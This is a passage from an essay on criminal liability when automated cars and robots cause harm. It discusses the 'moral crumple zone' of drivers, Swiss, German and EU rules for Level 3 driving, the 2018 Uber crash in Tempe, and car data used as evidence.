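This is honest, and it avoids the scapegoating that Danaher fears, but it may not satisfy many people. Respondents in Kneer and Christen's study strongly wanted someone to bear the blame. Gless said in the care robot example that society would not accept a death that ends with a payment, yet her proposal offers the family of a residual-risk victim nothing more. She can point to the ski instructor, whom many would not blame for an avalanche. People may come to see the most careful carmakers the same way, but probably only if they trust that someone has really checked how careful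 the company was.

### Punishing the company instead

Gless's co-author Thomas Weigend has since looked for a way to hold someone responsible when no individual culprit can be found. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, he argues that corporate punishment could in principle extend to harm from robots that a company controls and benefits from. He compares the company to a dog owner, who cannot predict everything the dog will do but can train and supervise it. He also mentions the worry that firms might replace employees with robots to escape the liability they would have for human staff.

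Weigend would punish a company only if its staff were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot, because punishing companies for every accident would discourage useful machines. The special liability would apply when nobody can trace the malfunction to a particular person, perhaps because several causes came together or because the machine learned something harmful on its own. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the company could have avoided the harm with proper diligence, for example by monitoring what the robot was learning.

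Weigend's proposal could change the outcome in the case of the ignored complaints. Customer service may have sent the reports to the wrong department, so the engineers may never have seen them. Perhaps no single employee did enough wrong to be convicted, but the company was clearly badly organised, and Weigend would let a court punish it. The careful company would go unpunished under his proposal too. He closes the gap that arises when the culprit is hard to find, but doesn't change how the 2016 article treats the residual risk. As an alternative to corporate punishment, he suggests that society might accept certain risks and compensate victims through insurance.

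The proposal also depends on whether a country is willing to punish companies at all. A German bill on corporate sanctions failed in 2021. Where several companies built the car, legislators would have to decide which of them to hold responsible.

Hörnle, in the Gless and Whalen-Bridge volume, would rely less on criminal law. She thinks it might be reasonable to treat merely releasing an unpredictable robot as negligent when such robots first appear. But in the long run she would prefer strict licensing and compensation without proof of fault, and would no longer punish people just for developing and marketing robots that learn. Licensing would also fill a gap in the 2016 proposal, which attributes the residual harm to society but does not specify who decides, before anyone is hurt, that society has accepted the risk.

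## Limits on blaming the person who drives or supervises the machine

If a court can't punish the car or a careful manufacturer, a prosecutor may still charge the person in the driver's seat. She switched the system on, and the manual probably told her to monitor it. Convicting her would close the responsibility gap, but it would be unjust if she could not have prevented the accident.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human closest to a complex automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure over which she had little control. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by buckling in a collision. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the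 autopilot had switched off, and the crew suddenly had to fly a plane they were used to monitoring. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

Gless applied the idea to criminal law in an essay on parking assistance in the *Jahrbuch zum Strassenverkehrsrecht 2022* (Landolt and Dähler 2022), a Swiss yearbook of traffic law. In her subtitle, she asks whether the human being will become the car's crumple zone. She writes that the bodywork protects the driver from the impact, but the driver may then have to face prosecution in the car's place.

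Parking is a useful example because cars already automate it to very different degrees. Some only beep when the driver gets too close to something. Others steer, accelerate and brake while the driver stands outside and holds down a button. With valet parking, the driver leaves the car at the entrance to a specially equipped garage and it finds a space by itself. Gless imagines that the safeguards fail and the car runs over a child playing between parked cars, where the sensors cannot detect the child.

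There are decent reasons to hold the driver responsible. Swiss traffic law has always required drivers to control their vehicles, partly because drivers benefit from using them. Similarly, a surgeon may not blindly trust an operating robot. Gless notes that the driver is the obvious candidate for a public that wants someone to blame, because she is visibly close to the car and enjoys its convenience. But legislators, too, chose to let cars drive themselves, and the driver's closeness to the car does not show that she did anything wrong.

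### What the law may ask of a driver

Because of the principle of blameworthiness, Gless first asks whether the driver could have acted differently when the harm occurred. A driver who holds down the button can stop the car by letting go, so she keeps some responsibility. A driver who has properly handed her car over to a valet system cannot stop it, and Gless doubts a court could blame her for what happens inside the garage.

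A prosecutor might look for an earlier mistake. German and Swiss lawyers speak of *Übernahmeverschulden* when someone takes on a task that she should have known she could not handle. A driver who starts a parking system without having learned from the manual how it works could be at fault for this. If she uses it where it is not allowed, that may be ordinary negligence. But Gless refuses to extend the idea to everyone who uses a machine they cannot fully control. The law permits drivers to switch on an approved system, so switching it on under the prescribed conditions cannot itself be the offence.

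The driver may also have a duty to step in if she knows something the system does not take into account. Gless gives the example of a woman who is still standing at the entrance when she realises that children have slipped into the closed garage. The same could apply if she knew, or should have known, that the car cannot park safely in the rain or that a sensor fails to recognise people in certain clothes. Even then, she is guilty only if she could have prevented the harm.

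A lot depends on how courts interpret "should have known". An ordinary driver cannot discover that a sensor misses people in dark coats unless the maker tells her. If courts expected her to know it anyway, she would again be blamed for the machine's failure.

Gless thinks legislators can broadly either keep drivers strictly responsible for whatever their cars do, within the limits of guilt, or release drivers who use an approved system as intended. She thinks the second option would probably require tighter liability for makers or vehicle keepers, because otherwise the public would bear the danger. She does not openly choose between the two, though her argument about guilt clearly favours the second. She rules out both punishing drivers who are not at fault and giving drivers a blanket exemption.

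Gless wants the law to decide which risks a driver may take in automated driving, as it has long done for ordinary driving. The history of the car gives her some support. The canton of Graubünden banned cars from public roads in 1900 because they were so dangerous. Today Swiss law accepts a good deal of that danger, and a driver who follows the rules commits no crime even if somebody is hurt. The country's accident prevention office estimates that driving 10 km/h faster on motorway stretches with a 120 km/h limit would cause about 15 more deaths a year.

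She treats doctors similarly in her essay for *Entwicklungen im Medizinrecht* (Baur, Gächter and colleagues 2024). Swiss criminal law lets people who work together rely on one another to follow the rules, provided they follow the rules themselves. Gless would let doctors rely on AI diagnosis too, but on the same terms as when they delegate work to a subordinate. They would have to choose a suitable system, set it up properly and keep checking it, and they would retain overall responsibility. Without some protection of this kind, the law might one day require doctors to use a system because it makes better diagnoses than they do, and then blame them for errors they could not foresee.

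### When a driver may look away

Engineers divide driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3 she does not have to watch while the system is driving, but must take over when it signals her to. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, and a Level 5 car needs no human driver anywhere.

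Level 3 creates the hardest legal problem because the driver may stop paying attention but must remain available. Since 2017, German law has allowed her to turn away from the traffic while an approved system is driving. She must stay alert enough to take over immediately if the system prompts her or if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer exist. The second duty is tricky because a driver who is lawfully reading her email can hardly miss a loud bang but may well miss a faded lane marking. It would make little sense to call the marking obvious to someone the law allows to look away.

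A 2021 reform went further and allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas of Germany. A "technical supervisor", who may work remotely, has to approve certain manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off in an emergency. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone does this job. The reform takes the burden off the person in the car, but it may only shift the blame for the machine's failures to someone in a control room, since a supervisor who receives an alarm two seconds before a collision is no better placed to prevent it than a driver would be.

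Switzerland was still debating its reform when Gless wrote about parking. The new rules came into force on 1 March 2025. A driver using an approved motorway system may let go of the steering wheel and no longer has to watch the traffic constantly, but she must be ready to take over whenever the system asks. Cars may also park themselves without a driver in approved garages, and driverless vehicles may use approved routes under remote supervision. The German parliament wrote the driver's duties into the statute, whereas the Swiss parliament left most of the detail to the government, which can change it more quickly.

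Gless warns that taking over from the car will become harder as the systems improve. Drivers will have to step in less often, and mostly in complicated situations for which they have had little practice. Lawyers cannot work out alone how quickly people can respond, so she wants psychologists and roboticists to help them.

### The search for European rules

The Council of Europe's feasibility study of September 2020, for which Gless was General Rapporteur, drew on answers from 36 member states. Its working group found two tendencies. Some countries left all responsibility with the driver, though they thought this might be unfair if she had followed every rule and the car was driving. Others let her take her attention off the road if she used the system properly and stayed ready to take over. In those countries it was unclear who would answer for a fatal accident if everybody had followed the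 rules, or how careless a driver had to be before she committed a crime. The group thought it could be unfair to convict her automatically for missing an instruction if she had too little time or technical knowledge to follow it.

France had come closest to a clear answer, at least for test drives. Under a 2019 law, the driver was not criminally liable while a properly activated system was in charge. She became liable again once the system had asked her to take over and a specified period had passed. The test permit holder was liable for negligent injuries if there was a fault in how the system had been put into operation.

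The study suggested that states discuss punishing users who ignore a system's instructions, for instance by driving on after it has detected signs of fatigue, and makers who supply wrong map data or design a dangerous system. It did not propose a fixed division of blame between driver and maker, and it left open how negligent a maker would have to be to be punished. It also suggested that driving schools teach people to use automated cars, which would make it fairer to expect drivers to know the system's limits.

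The Council of Europe then set up a committee to draft an instrument on AI and criminal law, with a focus on automated driving. The Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law* web page lists two committee meetings, in November 2021 and June 2022, but no finished text. In 2024 Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez were still setting out basic options in their discussion paper.

Gless and Katalin Ligeti of the University of Luxembourg argue that the European Union should set minimum rules on criminal liability for automated driving. In *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* (2023), they find that the Union had regulated the technology in detail and was updating its rules on damages, but had left criminal liability to the member states. They see the gap mainly at Levels 3 and 4. They say traditional criminal law does not clearly settle who is to blame if the system malfunctions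 and never prompts the driver to take over, or if it does prompt her and she cannot respond in time.

Gless and Ligeti would base criminal liability on the duties that European law already imposes. The makers' duties largely match those in the 2016 article. A driver who ignores a takeover request could be guilty of causing injury or death, but Gless and Ligeti think fairness requires limiting the liability of drivers and makers who meet their duties. Their proposal leaves the two difficult cases to lawmakers, but Gless's parking essay suggests that drivers did nothing wrong if they received no warning and had no obvious reason to intervene, or if they reacted as fast as a person can.

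It is doubtful that the Union could pass such rules. The Commission proposed a common blood alcohol limit for drivers in 1988, but member states blocked it because they wanted to decide the matter themselves. Gless and Ligeti reply that the Union already sets technical standards for automated cars, whereas it never set standards for drinking habits. The distinction is fair, but defining a crime of negligent killing would intrude on national law at least as much as setting an alcohol limit.

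Only one of the two civil liability proposals that Gless and Ligeti discuss became law. The EU adopted a new product liability directive in 2024, which expressly covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The Commission withdrew the other proposal, on AI liability, in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Gless and Ligeti expected the AI Act's requirement of human oversight to give drivers a larger role. The Act, adopted in 2024, largely exempts cars, as its draft did, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for vehicles. There is still no common European rule on when the driver of an automated car commits a crime.

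### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018 a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and brake if necessary. According to prosecutors, Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking turned off while its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed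 Uber's inadequate safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In her essay for Landolt and Dähler, Gless cites the prosecution of Vasquez as a reason to fear that drivers will be blamed for the technology's failures. Yet by Gless's own test, Vasquez is not a pure example of a crumple zone. She could have braked, watching was her job, and the safety board thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The case would be different if she had been watching and the car had swerved at Herzberg half a second before the impact.

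The more convincing complaint is that only Vasquez was blamed. Uber knew that people become inattentive when they watch a machine that rarely fails, yet it assigned one person to watch the car alone. Her negligence does not excuse the company's, and Weigend's proposal to punish badly organised companies would suit this case well.

### The car's data as evidence

A driver in court may also face evidence from her own car. In her essay for *Strafrecht als Risiko* (Brunhöber, Burchard and colleagues 2023), Gless describes a Swiss politician whose car hit a motor scooter and seriously injured its rider. An assistance system had earlier warned him that he was tired and advised a break. He first denied carelessness but then accepted a penalty order, and said that sleep apnoea he had not known about might have caused his fatigue.

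Such cases may become common, because the European Union has required driver-monitoring technology in new models since 2022 and in all new cars since 2024. A fatigue detector may track the driver's grip on the wheel, gaze, head position and eyelid movements. Unlike a speed camera, which measures one quantity, it combines many signals into an assessment that the driver is too tired to drive. Gless therefore calls it a witness in fact, although the law has no such category for machines.

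A driver cannot cross-examine the car about a warning it issued. An expert can explain in general how the software works, but may not get the necessary data if the maker claims trade secrecy, and often cannot reconstruct why the system issued the warning. The car also does not store everything about the road and the weather. Gless adds that the maker has its own interests in when the car issues warnings, because frequent warnings annoy customers but early ones help the maker shift responsibility to the driver after a crash. Judges may overlook these interests because people tend to regard machines as neutral.

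Gless finds support for drivers in case law. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Greek man convicted of fraud after the courts refused to produce the original cheques and extracts from the bank's computer log. Germany's constitutional court has recognised that motorists accused of speeding have a right to the raw data from the measuring device. Gless would extend this protection to assessments made by AI and treat those assessments as a separate category of evidence, with its own rules for checking their reliability.

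Raw data may not help the defence much if nobody can explain the system's conclusion. An independent test of how often the drowsiness detector wrongly classifies alert people as tired would probably be more useful. The data can also help drivers, for example by proving that the car never signalled them to take over. But makers still largely decide what their cars record, so drivers cannot count on having that proof.

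### Moving responsibility without losing attention

The title of Gless's 2016 essay, *„Mein Auto fuhr zu schnell, nicht ich!"* ("My car was speeding, not me!"), is an excuse that courts may hear more often. Monika Simmler offers a way to judge it in *Responsibility gap or responsibility shift?* (2024). She argues that as machines take over more of a task and a person decides less, the law can attribute less to that person and has to look more at others who shaped what the machine does. Thommen reaches a similar conclusion about driving in *Strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für autonomes Fahren* (2018). He would reduce drivers' duties in step with automation and end them for fully autonomous cars. He compares the technology to glasses, which the law already lets drivers use to make up for a weakness.

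One objection is that a supervisor who faces no legal punishment will stop paying attention. If Vasquez had known that no court could punish her, she would have had one less reason to put her phone away. Gless partly shares this worry, since she insists that nobody can escape responsibility simply by letting a robot drive.

The threat of punishment can influence choices such as watching television, drinking or ignoring an alarm. It does much less to prevent the slow loss of attention that most people experience after hours of watching a machine work properly. The company can do more about that by keeping shifts short, putting a second person in the car or fitting an alarm that detects when the driver looks down. It therefore seems fair to punish a supervisor for her choices and to hold the company responsible for making sure her job is one a person can do. At Level 3, this means giving her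 enough time to look up, understand what is happening and act.
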